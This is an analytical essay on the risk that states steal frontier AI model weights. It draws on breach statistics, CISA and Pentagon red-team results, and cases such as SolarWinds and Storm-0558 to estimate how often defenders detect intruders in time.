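Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model, and a rival with those methods can make better use of distilled answers. A state that wants to catch up may therefore try to obtain the weights, the methods and the distilled answers.

### Whether substitutes reduce the motive for theft

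If a Chinese company can get most of a model's abilities by asking it questions and training its own model on the answers (distillation), its government has less to gain from a risky operation to steal the weights. The public record is consistent with this, with many reports of distillation and no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. But this is weak evidence, because a successful state theft might never become public. Also, while a company distils models to build a competitive product, an intelligence service may want the unreleased model that its rival's military will use.

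Anthropic argues that the motive to steal model weights will grow. According to rud.is's summary of its reasoning, stricter customer checks, limits on customers' option to have no data stored, and defences against distillation all make it harder to use the company's models without safeguards. Stealing the weights then becomes more attractive.

A simple calculation shows how both views can be right. Suppose that having the model is worth *V* to a state, that substitutes already provide a share *s* of that value, that an attempted theft succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempt costs *c*, including the consequences of getting caught. The state's expected gain from attempting the theft as well is

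*p*(1 − *s*)*V* − *c*

If the model is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20, the gain varies as follows:

| Situation | Share available from substitutes | Chance that theft succeeds | Expected gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation works well | 60% | 50% | 0 |
| The developer blocks much of it | 30% | 50% | 15 |
| The developer also protects the weights better | 30% | 25% | −2.5 |

In the first row, the state has no reason to steal the weights. Blocking distillation gives it a reason, as Anthropic predicts, and better protection for the weights then removes that reason.

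These numbers might suit a routine operation. But if the model were worth 1,000 to the state, an attempt would be worthwhile in all three rows. In the last row, the developer would have to reduce the chance of theft to below 3% before an attempt stopped being worthwhile. Substitutes may therefore divert some ordinary espionage from the weights, but they are unlikely to satisfy a state that considers the model a top priority.

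The shift from distillation to theft that Anthropic expects has probably not gone very far, because distillation is still possible. One of Anthropic's defences is to show customers summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a copier less to learn from. In the company's tests, its defences clearly reduced what a copied model gained in coding and cyber tasks, but the results for biology were mixed. According to rud.is, Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to evade them. Developers that improve these defences without also strengthening the protection of their weights may push their most capable rivals towards theft while it is still fairly easy.

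## What breach statistics can and cannot show

The detection rates in the calculations so far were illustrative. Yearly statistics on security breaches cover thousands of intrusions, but they can't supply real detection rates because they include only intrusions that somebody found, and so can't show how many escape notice. They are good evidence of how intruders get in and how long they stay before somebody finds them.

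### Who counts the breaches

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins that victims hired Mandiant, a Google business, to investigate. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises the latest edition of IBM's yearly study of what breaches cost. The Ponemon Institute conducted that study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it, according to IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly count of zero-days.

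| Publication | Who collected the data | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Its own investigators | Targeted attacks that took over 500,000 hours to investigate | 2025 |
| Verizon | Verizon and almost 100 contributors | More than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries | November 2024 to October 2025 |
| IBM | The Ponemon Institute | 602 organisations that had suffered a breach | March 2025 to February 2026 |
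| Charrier and colleagues | Google's researchers, who also used public reports | 90 zero-days that attackers had used | 2025 |

Google, Verizon and IBM all sell security services. This gives them a reason to make threats look serious and products look effective, although it doesn't make their counts wrong. IBM, for example, says that AI and automation save organisations an average of $1.93 million per breach. Organisations that can afford such tools may also have better security staff, which could explain part of the savings.

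### How long intruders stay

The median dwell time in Mandiant's 2025 cases was 14 days. Fixed Intel, a news aggregator, gives earlier medians of 146 days for 2015, 10 for 2023 and 11 for 2024. The median has risen since 2023, but intruders were still typically discovered about ten times sooner in 2025 than in 2015.

Spies stayed much longer, for a median of 122 days. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities and so start as insiders. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Google has linked to Chinese espionage, lasted 393 days on average.

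Shorter dwell times support the intruder's dilemma only if stealing the weights takes longer than discovering the thief. Suppose that an intruder whom somebody eventually finds faces the same chance of discovery every day. If the median dwell time is *m* days, the share of these intruders found within *t* days is

1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>

| Time the thief needs | Found in time if the median is 14 days | Found in time if the median is 122 days |
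|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 14% | 2% |
| 23 days | 68% | 12% |
| 90 days | 99% | 40% |
| 1 year | over 99% | 87% |

A thief would need 23 days to copy out 2 terabytes under the egress limit in the earlier example. The overall median suggests that somebody would usually notice before the copying finished, but the espionage median suggests that the copying would usually finish first. The table slightly overstates the defender's chances because it leaves out the time needed to respond.

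Part of the fall in dwell times probably comes from ransomware rather than better detection. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, and demand money. A gang that finishes within a week has a short dwell time because it announces itself. Its attack has already succeeded by then, so these cases are not evidence that defenders catch thieves in time.

Some criminals have also become much faster at the start of an attack. One group often breaks in and passes its access to another. According to Mandiant, the median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If a security team treats the first alert as minor, a more dangerous group may already have access by the time the team responds.

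IBM's figures for discovery look far worse than Mandiant's. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives IBM's averages as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. One reason for the difference is that IBM uses the mean, which a few long cases can raise. If victims discovered nine intrusions after 10 days each and a tenth after 1,740 days, the median would be 10 days and the mean 183.

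IBM's total has also changed much less than Mandiant's median. CyberScoop (2025) reported the previous edition's total of 241 days as a nine-year low. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the latest increase as the first after five years of improvement. The two trends would be consistent if victims had become much better at discovering noisy intruders but not quiet ones, although the samples differ too much to be sure.

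The 64 days correspond to the response time in Schwartau's rule. If an average victim in IBM's sample noticed a 23-day transfer of weights on the first day, the transfer would still finish six weeks before the victim contained the breach. An AI developer should do much better, since it can cut off the transfer before removing the intruder from the rest of its network.

### Who notices first

Victims were the first to notice in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024. The split was different for ransomware:

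| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 41% |
| Another outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

If ransomware gangs were the only attackers who revealed themselves, ransomware accounted for about 32% of all cases (14 divided by 44). Victims would then have been the first to notice in about 57% of non-ransomware cases, and outsiders in about 43%. So even in a sample that includes only discovered intrusions, many victims didn't know about the intrusion until someone told them.

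The 52% covers only discovered intrusions, so it is not a detection rate. If there were one undiscovered intrusion for every case in Mandiant's files, victims would have found 26% of all intrusions themselves. If there were nine, they would have found about 5%.

### How intruders get in

Mandiant and Verizon both found that software flaws were the most common way for attackers to get in. Their other categories match only roughly. Verizon's "pretexting", for example, means deceiving someone through a live conversation, often by phone but sometimes through messages.

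| Route | Mandiant | Verizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 32% | 31% |
| Phishing | 6% (email only) | 16% |
| Voice phishing or pretexting | 11% | 6% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | – | 13% |
| Access from an earlier compromise | 10% | – |

These figures support the defender's dilemma at the point of entry. Attackers use many routes, and a company that blocked the most common one would still face the rest. Verizon's figures leave out accidents and misuse of access by insiders, which are further routes.

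Patching is also slow. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a complete fix was 43 days, and even the best performers fixed only 30 to 40% of instances within a week of finding them.

Faster patching would not have stopped some of these attacks. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers began exploiting a flaw, on average, a week before its patch came out. That average covers only exploited flaws, so it doesn't show that attackers find most flaws before the makers do.

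Verizon's analysis of permissions inside organisations is the strongest evidence about what happens after an intruder gets in. In 16% of the organisations, an intruder with an ordinary user's access had roughly an 80% or better chance of taking over a key administrator account or system, so getting in was nearly all the attacker had to do. An AI developer can test its own network in the same way, and should be worried if an intruder could easily get from an ordinary laptop to the servers that hold the weights.

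Suppliers are another source of risk. Other companies were involved in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, up from 30% the year before. Verizon's definition is broad and includes flaws in a supplier's software, so intruders did not necessarily enter through a supplier's network in all of these cases. The figure still gives developers reason to worry about the cloud companies that hold copies of their weights.

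### Spies and zero-days

Verizon identified state-affiliated attackers in close to 15% of breaches. Among breaches with a known motive, espionage was a motive in 71% of those at utilities, 33% in public administration, 16% in the information sector and 2% in healthcare. Utilities and hospitals therefore face very different attackers, and an average across all industries is not an accurate description of the attackers either one faces.

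These shares depend on what Verizon can collect. Verizon recently expanded its bulk collection of data on major public espionage and extortion campaigns, so a single public campaign can add many cases. Mandiant instead counts "threat clusters", which are sets of related attacker activity. Espionage accounted for 16% of these clusters in 2025, double its share in 2024.

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 affected products for businesses, and about half of those were security or networking products. The researchers attributed at least 10 zero-days to Chinese espionage groups, nine to financially motivated groups and none to North Korea. They attributed more to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors sell hacking tools, so a government no longer needs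 to discover a flaw itself to exploit one.

The count of 90 zero-days gives some support to both dilemmas. It supports the defender's dilemma because it confirms that attackers find new ways in every year. It supports the intruder's dilemma because somebody discovered all 90, which shows that using a zero-day doesn't guarantee that an attacker stays undetected. But the count doesn't show what proportion of zero-days are discovered. It would be 90 if attackers used 180 and defenders found half of them, or if attackers used 900 and defenders found a tenth.

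RAND estimated that each top cyber-capable nation can mount more than 100 standard operations a year, far more than the 10 zero-days traced to Chinese groups. Many operations may not need a zero-day, and several may share one. Another possible explanation is that most of the zero-days were never detected.

This last possibility is more likely because of where spies prefer to use zero-days. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Charrier and colleagues traced to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and edge devices, such as the routers that connect a company's network to the internet. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. The researchers found 14 zero-days in edge devices and thought the true number was probably higher.

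Counts from 2025 may also already be out of date. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case Google has identified of an attacker using a zero-day exploit that the company believes AI helped to develop.

### What never enters the data

A hypothetical example shows how such statistics can mislead. Suppose extortion gangs and spies each make 500 attempts to break into a group of companies in one year, and the companies block 450 of each. In all 50 successful extortion break-ins, the gang demands money after five days. The companies discover 20 of the 50 successful spy break-ins, each after 120 days, and never discover the other 30.

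| | Gangs | Spies | What the breach statistics would contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 500 | 500 | Nothing |
| Blocked at the start | 450 | 450 | Nothing |
| Got in | 50 | 50 | 70 intrusions |
| Time before discovery | 5 days | 120 days for 20, never for 30 | Median of 5 days |

The statistics omit the 90% of attempts that the companies blocked and the 60% of successful spies that they never detected. The median of five days describes only the gangs. If the gangs stopped attacking, the median would rise to 120 days even if no company got worse at detection.

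In real extortion cases, criminals tell their victims about the theft, whereas a spy with the same data would keep quiet. Charrier and colleagues describe criminals who had begun exploiting a flaw in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025. From about late September, they emailed executives at many organisations to say that they had stolen the organisations' data.

Verizon acknowledges most of these problems. Its researchers call their data a sample of convenience and note that victims don't yet know about many breaches, that classified cases are less likely to reach them, and that ransomware may be overrepresented in their sample. In an appendix to the same publication, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers against treating its percentages as probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware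 attack.

Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised person obtained data. A company that catches an intruder just before the theft has not suffered a breach, so breach counts omit the kind of defensive success that the intruder's dilemma predicts. The share of Verizon's incidents that were breaches (22,625 of 31,861, or 71%) doesn't measure how often thieves succeed. The incidents include lost laptops and attacks that only knock websites offline, and leave out attempts that defenders blocked before they did any harm.

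Even reported dwell times can be too short, because many organisations delete their security logs after 90 days and skilled intruders sometimes erase the evidence themselves. An investigator who arrives a year after the break-in may be unable to tell when it began.

Finally, few of the victims resemble a frontier AI developer. Among the breached organisations whose size Verizon knew, 94% had at most 1,000 employees. Only 40% of organisations in IBM's study said they used access controls on AI models and data, a basic protection for weights. A leading developer should detect more than these victims did, but it may also face far better attackers.

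### A range for state intruders

The espionage figures still allow a rough estimate of how often a typical victim would catch a state-backed thief already inside its systems. The estimate depends on the share of such intruders who are ever discovered and the share of those discoveries that come before the theft is complete. The table above gives the second share, using Mandiant's median of 122 days. Nobody knows the first, so the next table shows the estimate for three assumed values.

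| Share of state intruders that anyone ever discovers | Caught before a 23-day theft ends | Caught before a 90-day theft ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12% | 40% |
| 50% | 6% | 20% |
| 25% | 3% | 10% |

This gives a range of 3% to 40%. Spread over ten equally risky stages, that is a 0.3% to 5% chance of catching the intruder at each stage. The top of the range matches the earlier estimate for an intruder who uses real accounts and blends in with administrators. In the more optimistic example, defenders had a 20% chance at each stage and caught 89% of intruders. Mandiant's espionage median would give 89% only if every state intruder were eventually discovered and each theft took about 13 months.

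This is weak evidence about a leading AI developer. The lowest share in the table, 25%, is a guess, and the true share could be lower. The calculation also assumes a constant daily chance of discovery, which would be wrong if a large transfer of weights stood out more than ordinary spying. A developer with a strict egress limit and close monitoring of one file could do much better than the victims in Mandiant's sample.

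The range also leaves out every attempt that fails at the start. If a developer blocked 80% of state campaigns before they gained a foothold, and caught between 3% and 40% of the rest in time, it would stop 81% to 88% of them. If it blocked none, it would stop only 3% to 40%. Breach statistics can't show which case applies. Red teams can help, because they know about every attempt they make, including the ones that fail and the ones that nobody notices.

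## What red-team tests of well-defended organisations found

A red team records everything it does, so after a test the organisation can count the actions its staff missed, which breach statistics can't show. If testers take 13 conspicuous actions and the defenders react to three, the detection rate for those actions is 23%.

Those figures come from a test CISA (2023) carried out at a large American infrastructure operator. The agency tests organisations that ask for a test, and it can test federal agencies without warning. It occasionally publishes the results without naming the organisation. Four of its advisories describe tests of five organisations.

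### Three months at an infrastructure operator

The operator, which had sites across the United States, asked for the test, and the team spent three months on it in 2022. The operator regularly tested its own security, and the team found no easy way in through the more than three million internet addresses it was allowed to examine. The team obtained scrambled passwords for 610 accounts used by programs but could not crack any of them.

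The red team sent tailored emails to seven employees, and two fell for them. After a second round of emails, the team took over the central login system, which controls who can use which computers, and spread to several sites.

The red team aimed to get into two particularly sensitive business systems. It reached computers connected to both but did not get into either system. One required a second proof of identity besides the password, and the team ran out of time before it could look for a way around this or try its plan for the other system. CISA thought that plan was viable, so a longer test might have ended differently.

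Nobody noticed the team during this phase, although CISA lists ten kinds of risky activity that the defenders could have noticed. Missing all ten would be more than five times as likely if the chance of noticing each one were 5% rather than 20%, but one test isn't enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

The team then tried to provoke a reaction with 13 actions. Staff isolated a computer that was gathering information about the network, antivirus software removed a well-known malicious file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. The other ten actions got no reaction. In one of them, the team easily sent a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the network, because most servers could send anything to the internet.

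CISA recommended that the operator learn what normal activity on its network looks like, so that it can spot unusual activity, and require stronger proof of identity wherever possible. During the test, an identity check had held up the testers when no detector had.

### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023 CISA began a test of a large federal agency under its SILENTSHIELD programme, which simulates a long operation by state hackers. The agency's security team got no warning. The test lasted about eight months. The testers operated covertly for the first five and worked with the defenders for the last three.

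The testers entered one part of the network through a web server with a known flaw. They promptly reported this to the few employees who knew about the test, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch. The testers gained full control of that part of the network but couldn't get from there into the main office network, so they entered it separately with a phishing email. Inside, they found a file of passwords that a former employee had left behind. They then took over the login system, reached the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection, and moved into another organisation's network.

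After five months, the team announced itself to the agency's security staff, who did not appear to be investigating. Security software had quarantined several of the testers' programs, but staff did not always read its alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd network behaviour without telling the security team. The testers noticed and re-established their access elsewhere. The intruder's dilemma depends on one sign being enough for the defender to start a response, but in this test a clumsy response warned the testers.

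A bug in one of the testers' programs also caused 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in a single afternoon, which the agency's tools did not flag as unusual. If the afternoon lasted five hours, the traffic averaged about 0.4 megabytes a second, less than half the illustrative egress limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that rate, 2 terabytes of weights would take 52 days to copy. If such traffic had continued to go unflagged, a thief could have copied the weights almost three times before the testers announced themselves. Organisations that set an egress limit therefore also need to monitor traffic below it.

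The agency was used to catching its own red team, which relied on particular tools. CISA's team used different tools and got past nearly all of the agency's detection. Defenders found one of the team's programs and wrote a rule to recognise it, which uncovered several similar programs but none from the team's six other toolsets. A team with seven toolsets gives defenders much less to recognise than the attacker who kept reusing the same tools against Lockheed Martin.

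CISA concluded that the agency it tested needed better barriers between parts of its network, fuller logs, lists of approved software and detection based on behaviour. The agency kept many logs for only 60 to 90 days, which was shorter than the intrusion. Its defenders improved during the last three months, responding measurably faster and using new rules that uncovered activity they had missed. This supports the assumption that defenders can learn between attempts, although these defenders had the attackers' help.

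### Defenders who fought back

CISA's 2024 advisory *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes another test of about three months, against an infrastructure operator that was harder to break into. The testers sent deceptive emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security control they didn't know about kept the testers out. The testers then found a backdoor on a web server, probably left over from an earlier programme that invited outsiders to look for flaws.

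CISA reported the backdoor immediately because it also exposed the operator to real attackers. The report alerted the defenders, who took the website off the internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over several weeks, they removed the testers from all but four computers.

By then the testers had taken over the login system, about two weeks after getting in. They reached some of the operator's sensitive business systems, but the defenders delayed them on the way to many others. They saw an industrial control screen but found no way to take over the equipment behind it. The testers and the operator's contacts later agreed that the defenders should stop blocking the testers and only watch, so we don't know whether the defenders would have cleared the last four computers.

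The defenders found one compromised server by noticing that somebody was using a powerful login key at unusual times and for unusually long periods. MITRE recommends this kind of behavioural detection, and here it worked on a live network. But to shut the intruders out of that server, the operator would have had to turn it off, disrupting hundreds of systems. An AI developer could face a similar choice if it found an intruder on the servers that handle customer requests, and any hesitation would delay its response to the intrusion.

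This test also included a mock theft of a gigabyte of data. The first attempt failed, probably because a filter blocked the outgoing traffic, but the second succeeded. The operator cut the connection hours later, after the gigabyte had been copied. The same response could stop a thief from copying a whole model, because the file is much larger. If the response took six hours, a thief limited to 1 megabyte a second would have copied about 22 gigabytes, or 1% of a 2-terabyte file.

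### Two organisations, one set of methods

The newest results, from August 2026, come close to a controlled experiment because the testers attacked a government body and a water organisation at the same time, with similar methods (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026).

The government body did not respond to the intrusion. Thousands of false alarms, some ranked as more serious than the real ones, hid the testers' activity, an example of the base-rate problem Axelsson described. The Hacker News reports that staff dismissed one genuine alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the server. The body also had several security operations centres that couldn't see each other's information. The testers read the security staff's email to check whether anyone had noticed them.

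*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that three employees at the water organisation clicked on a malicious link. Security staff cut off their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, before the testers could go any further. That is fast enough against human attackers but may be too slow against an AI model.

To see what would have happened if nobody had reacted, the testers had the organisation's contacts give them access to one ordinary computer. From there they took over the login system and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services. According to Starks, defenders caught them again on a machine at the edge of the industrial network. The Hacker News adds that this machine could not connect to the internet, so the testers could not control it from outside, and they never entered the industrial systems.

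The water organisation had many of the same internal weaknesses as the government body. It did better because its security team read the alarms and had the authority to act on them. Its success was somewhat fragile, because an intruder who got past the first response, or an insider who never triggered it, would have found the network fairly easy to move through.

### What the five tests add up to

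| Organisation | Did defenders stop the team without help? | How far the team got | What it failed to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | No | Login system and computers next to its targets | Both target systems |
| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | No | Most sensitive servers and another organisation | Nothing reported |
| Infrastructure operator, published in 2024 | No, they reacted after a tip-off | Login system and some sensitive systems | Industrial equipment |
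| Government body, published in 2026 | No | Three sensitive systems and cloud services | Nothing reported |
| Water organisation, published in 2026 | Yes, within 20 minutes | Sensitive systems and cloud services, after being let in | Industrial systems |

Defenders detected one attack in five, or 20%, but with so few tests the true rate for similar organisations could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, at 95% confidence. If an attack has ten equally risky stages, a 20% rate means roughly a 2% chance of detection per stage. The estimate from breach statistics was between 0.3% and 5% per stage for state intruders. The two kinds of evidence have different flaws, so their rough agreement gives the estimates some support.

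The five organisations are not a random sample. Most had volunteered, which suggests they took security more seriously than average. Starks notes that CISA rarely publishes its results, so it may choose the most instructive cases. However, CISA says that its teams commonly gain access to the central login system and that few defenders can secure and monitor it quickly, so the published cases are probably typical in that respect.

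Barriers around the most important systems worked better than detection. In three of the five tests, the team failed to reach the systems that the organisation had separated most carefully. The team did reach the most sensitive servers at the federal agency, where those servers had no special protection. This is encouraging for AI developers, who can build strong barriers around a weight file more easily than around a whole company.

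Short tests make barriers look stronger than they would over a longer period, though. If a barrier has a 90% chance of holding for three months and the risk stays constant, it has only a 43% chance of holding for two years.

### The Pentagon's experience

American military testers have been finding the same problems for longer. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. Nearly all the major weapon systems that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could endanger their missions. The testers used fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed. One two-person team got into a system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another copied 100 gigabytes of data.

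Those systems were important, but few were well defended. Officials told GAO that weapons programmes had paid little attention to cybersecurity until around 2014, so the results are a poor guide to what a determined defender can do. They do show that a military's most valuable equipment can have poor security for years, and a developer's weights may likewise be poorly protected despite their value.

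One system in the review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get close to it, so it would have done well in a test that simulated only remote hackers. This is one reason RAND wants red teams at its third security level and above to act as insiders.

The Pentagon's testing office found in fiscal year 2018 that red teams were having more trouble breaking into military networks (Edwards, 2019, *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*). But the office estimated that defences weren't improving faster than the abilities of potential adversaries. According to MeriTalk, the office based its assessment on 50 tests with military commands and services and nearly 70 other events, far more than the handful of tests that CISA has published.

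If attackers improve as fast as defences, a red team that keeps using the same methods could find a network harder to break into every year even though the risk from state attackers hasn't fallen.

Despite its large testing programme, DOT&E, the same Pentagon office, still had too little data in fiscal year 2025 to judge how well a major system of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, would hold up under cyberattack.

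### How testers differ from a state

A state has several advantages over these testers, most obviously time. KPBS (2018) reports that the military testers could not spend months or years extracting data and gaining control of networks, and did not have free rein to attack contractors' systems. CISA's covert phases lasted at most five months in the tests with a stated duration. On RAND's scale, that is typical of a criminal gang's operation, whereas a state's operation has a year or more.

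Testers also obey rules that spies ignore, such as not bribing employees or threatening their families. CISA's team left the federal agency's logs intact so that the defenders could study them. It succeeded there with publicly known methods and no zero-day. When testers find a dangerous flaw, they may have to report it, which is how the defenders in the 2024 advisory learned that something was wrong.

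But testers have advantages too. Staff let them into the water organisation's network and called off the defenders in the 2024 case. Testers also lose little if they are caught, so they may take risks that a state would avoid. And they mostly had to prove that they could reach a system, while someone stealing weights would also have to get terabytes of data out.

If a team starting outside can reach the most sensitive servers with public methods, as one did at the federal agency, a capable state very probably could too. A test in which the team is given access at the start shows only what happens after the outer defences fail. Suppose a state had a 20% chance of getting past the water organisation's first response, and then a 90% chance of reaching what the testers reached. Each campaign would have an 18% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of five independent campaigns succeeded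 would be 63%.

A good result is harder to interpret than a bad one. The water organisation showed that it can stop some competent attackers from getting in, but its staff have not had to recognise the tools of an OC5 operation, so the test does not show how well they would do.

### Applying the results to AI developers

These tests covered infrastructure operators, government bodies and weapons, not AI developers, so they are indirect evidence about model weights. The office networks are probably the most comparable, because AI companies also have employees who open emails and a central system that manages their accounts. A developer should assume that a good team can compromise both.

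The outcome then depends on whether control of the login system is enough to reach the weights. At the first infrastructure operator, that control did not get the red team to either target within three months. Physical security keys, approval by a second person and separate administrators for the weight servers could protect a developer in the same way, provided that an intruder who controls the ordinary accounts can't disable these safeguards.

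A developer could test this directly by giving a red team control of the office login system and asking it to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights. The team should have many months, since a three-month test would miss slow methods, and nobody should warn the staff who monitor the network. The test would also show how much of the file left the network before anyone reacted.

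## Intrusions into hard targets and AI companies

Testers stop once they have demonstrated a weakness, whereas real intruders continue until they are stopped or have what they came for. Real cases can therefore show whether the victim discovered the intruder before or after the loss, which matters most for a file that can't be taken back. Like breach statistics, these cases leave out undetected thieves. The stage counts are rough because investigators divide intrusions into stages differently.

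### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company as early as January 2019, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022). GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) reports that the intruders rehearsed by adding test code to Orion, then from February 2020 hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds sent out in its ordinary updates. Nearly 18,000 customers received the backdoor, and the intruders picked a smaller number of valuable ones to exploit.

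The attackers worked in at least six stages: they entered SolarWinds, rehearsed, planted the backdoor, connected to customers who had installed it, extended their access inside the chosen networks, and took data. The operation compromised nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to The Washington Times (2021), and the US government's cyber defences did not detect it.

One agency, the Justice Department, did notice unusual traffic in late May 2020, from a server running a trial version of Orion. Schneier on Security's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, citing Wired, reports that the department didn't realise what it had found. Like the staff at Target, it had a real warning but didn't act on it in time.

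The security company FireEye exposed the operation six months later. FireEye testified to Congress that an alert in late November showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye investigated anyway. More than 100 of its staff worked almost around the clock to find out what had happened.

This is the most persuasive example of the intruder's dilemma, because one small sign at one victim exposed an operation that had been running for nearly two years. But the discovery came too late for FireEye, which had already lost about 300 of its own security tools (Krebs on Security, 2020), and for many of the other victims. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022) complained that the government was still removing the intruders from agency networks six months later.

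The number of victims helped to expose the operation. If each of the 109 had an independent 1% chance of discovering it, the chance that at least one would do so was 67%. A thief who broke into a single AI developer, using tools reserved for that job, would face only that 1% chance of being discovered, and the developer couldn't rely on another victim to discover the operation.

The intruders were also patient. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told senators that the intruders had spent several months in the company's network but were active for only a few hours at a time, sometimes a week apart, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network*. That pace suits the theft of small files. Under an egress limit of 1 megabyte a second, a thief who worked three hours a week would need about three and a half years to copy 2 terabytes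 of weights. If the thief could first compress the file 16-fold, the lowest ratio that Brown and colleagues found, copying it would take about 12 weeks.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In 2023 a Chinese espionage group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen signing key to read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft's systems used such keys to confirm that a person had logged in, so anyone with one could forge a login. The Cyber Safety Review Board called these keys the equivalent of a cloud company's crown jewels. The key is therefore more comparable to model weights than most stolen data is, though it is far smaller.

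The theft had at least four stages: the group had to get into Microsoft's systems, obtain the key, find a flaw that let a key for consumer accounts open business accounts, and use forged logins to download mail. Microsoft did not detect the first three. It had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed, and it had no automatic warning about old keys still active. The CSRB found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable.

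Nobody has established how the group got the key, though Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. Microsoft suspects a link to a 2021 intrusion, in which the group entered its network through the laptop of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, but it has no specific evidence for this. If the suspicion is right, the group stole the key about two years before anyone noticed. A developer whose weights had leaked in the same way might learn of the theft only when somebody used them carelessly, which a spy agency running the model on its own computers would have little reason to do.

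The State Department's custom rule exposed the operation. The rule had produced false alarms before, and staff classed this alert as only moderately serious, but they investigated it. By then the intruders had downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails. State noticed the intrusion on 15 June, but Microsoft didn't disable the key until 24 June, and the group got into six more of the department's accounts in the last four days of that period.

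The case also offers some evidence that failure sets a state back. Microsoft told the CSRB that an earlier disruption had forced the group to use simpler infrastructure, which was easier to identify once the intrusion was discovered. But almost as soon as Microsoft disabled the key, the group began sending phishing emails to try to get back in. Investigators have linked the group to the 2011 theft from RSA that preceded the attack on Lockheed Martin, so it had been targeting the keys to other people's systems for at least 12 years.

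### Phone networks, power and water

Two other Chinese groups show how long a state can stay inside a network by using legitimate accounts and software already installed there. US agencies said in February 2024 that one of them, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. It apparently wanted to be able to disrupt power, water and transport in a crisis. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Massachusetts, which learned of the intrusion when the FBI called.

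The group had completed at least three stages by getting in, staying in and learning its way around. No publicly known sabotage followed, so the group was exposed before it did the worst harm. That was a success for the defenders, but it depended on the attackers choosing to wait, and someone who wants to copy weights has no reason to wait for a war.

Salt Typhoon set out to collect information and succeeded. The White House said in December 2024 that the group had broken into nine American telecommunications companies, and officials said it had collected the call records of more than a million people. The operation took at least three stages, because the group had to enter the networks, spread through them and collect data without being noticed. Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, said her agency had seen the group on government networks before anyone knew about the telecom intrusions.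 That discovery led investigators to servers the group was renting, and from there to more of the operation.

T-Mobile did better. It said in November 2024 that intruders had come in through another provider's network, and that it had cut them off before they reached customers' calls or messages. It couldn't be certain who they were. As in CISA's two simultaneous tests, similar organisations had very different results.

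### A specialist and a vault

Even organisations with expertise in detection can miss intruders. MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, announced in April 2024 that a state group had broken into one of its research networks. The intruders entered in late 2023 through zero-days in a remote-access product, took over legitimate users' sessions, moved to the servers that hosted the network's virtual machines, and sent some data out in January. MITRE had followed the official advice for securing the product but didn't notice the intruders moving deeper into the network.

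MITRE's staff noticed suspicious activity about three months after the break-in, too late to protect the research network. The intruders had also tried to reach the main corporate network, which was more important. The barrier between the two networks kept them out of it while they went undetected, as barriers did in three of CISA's five tests.

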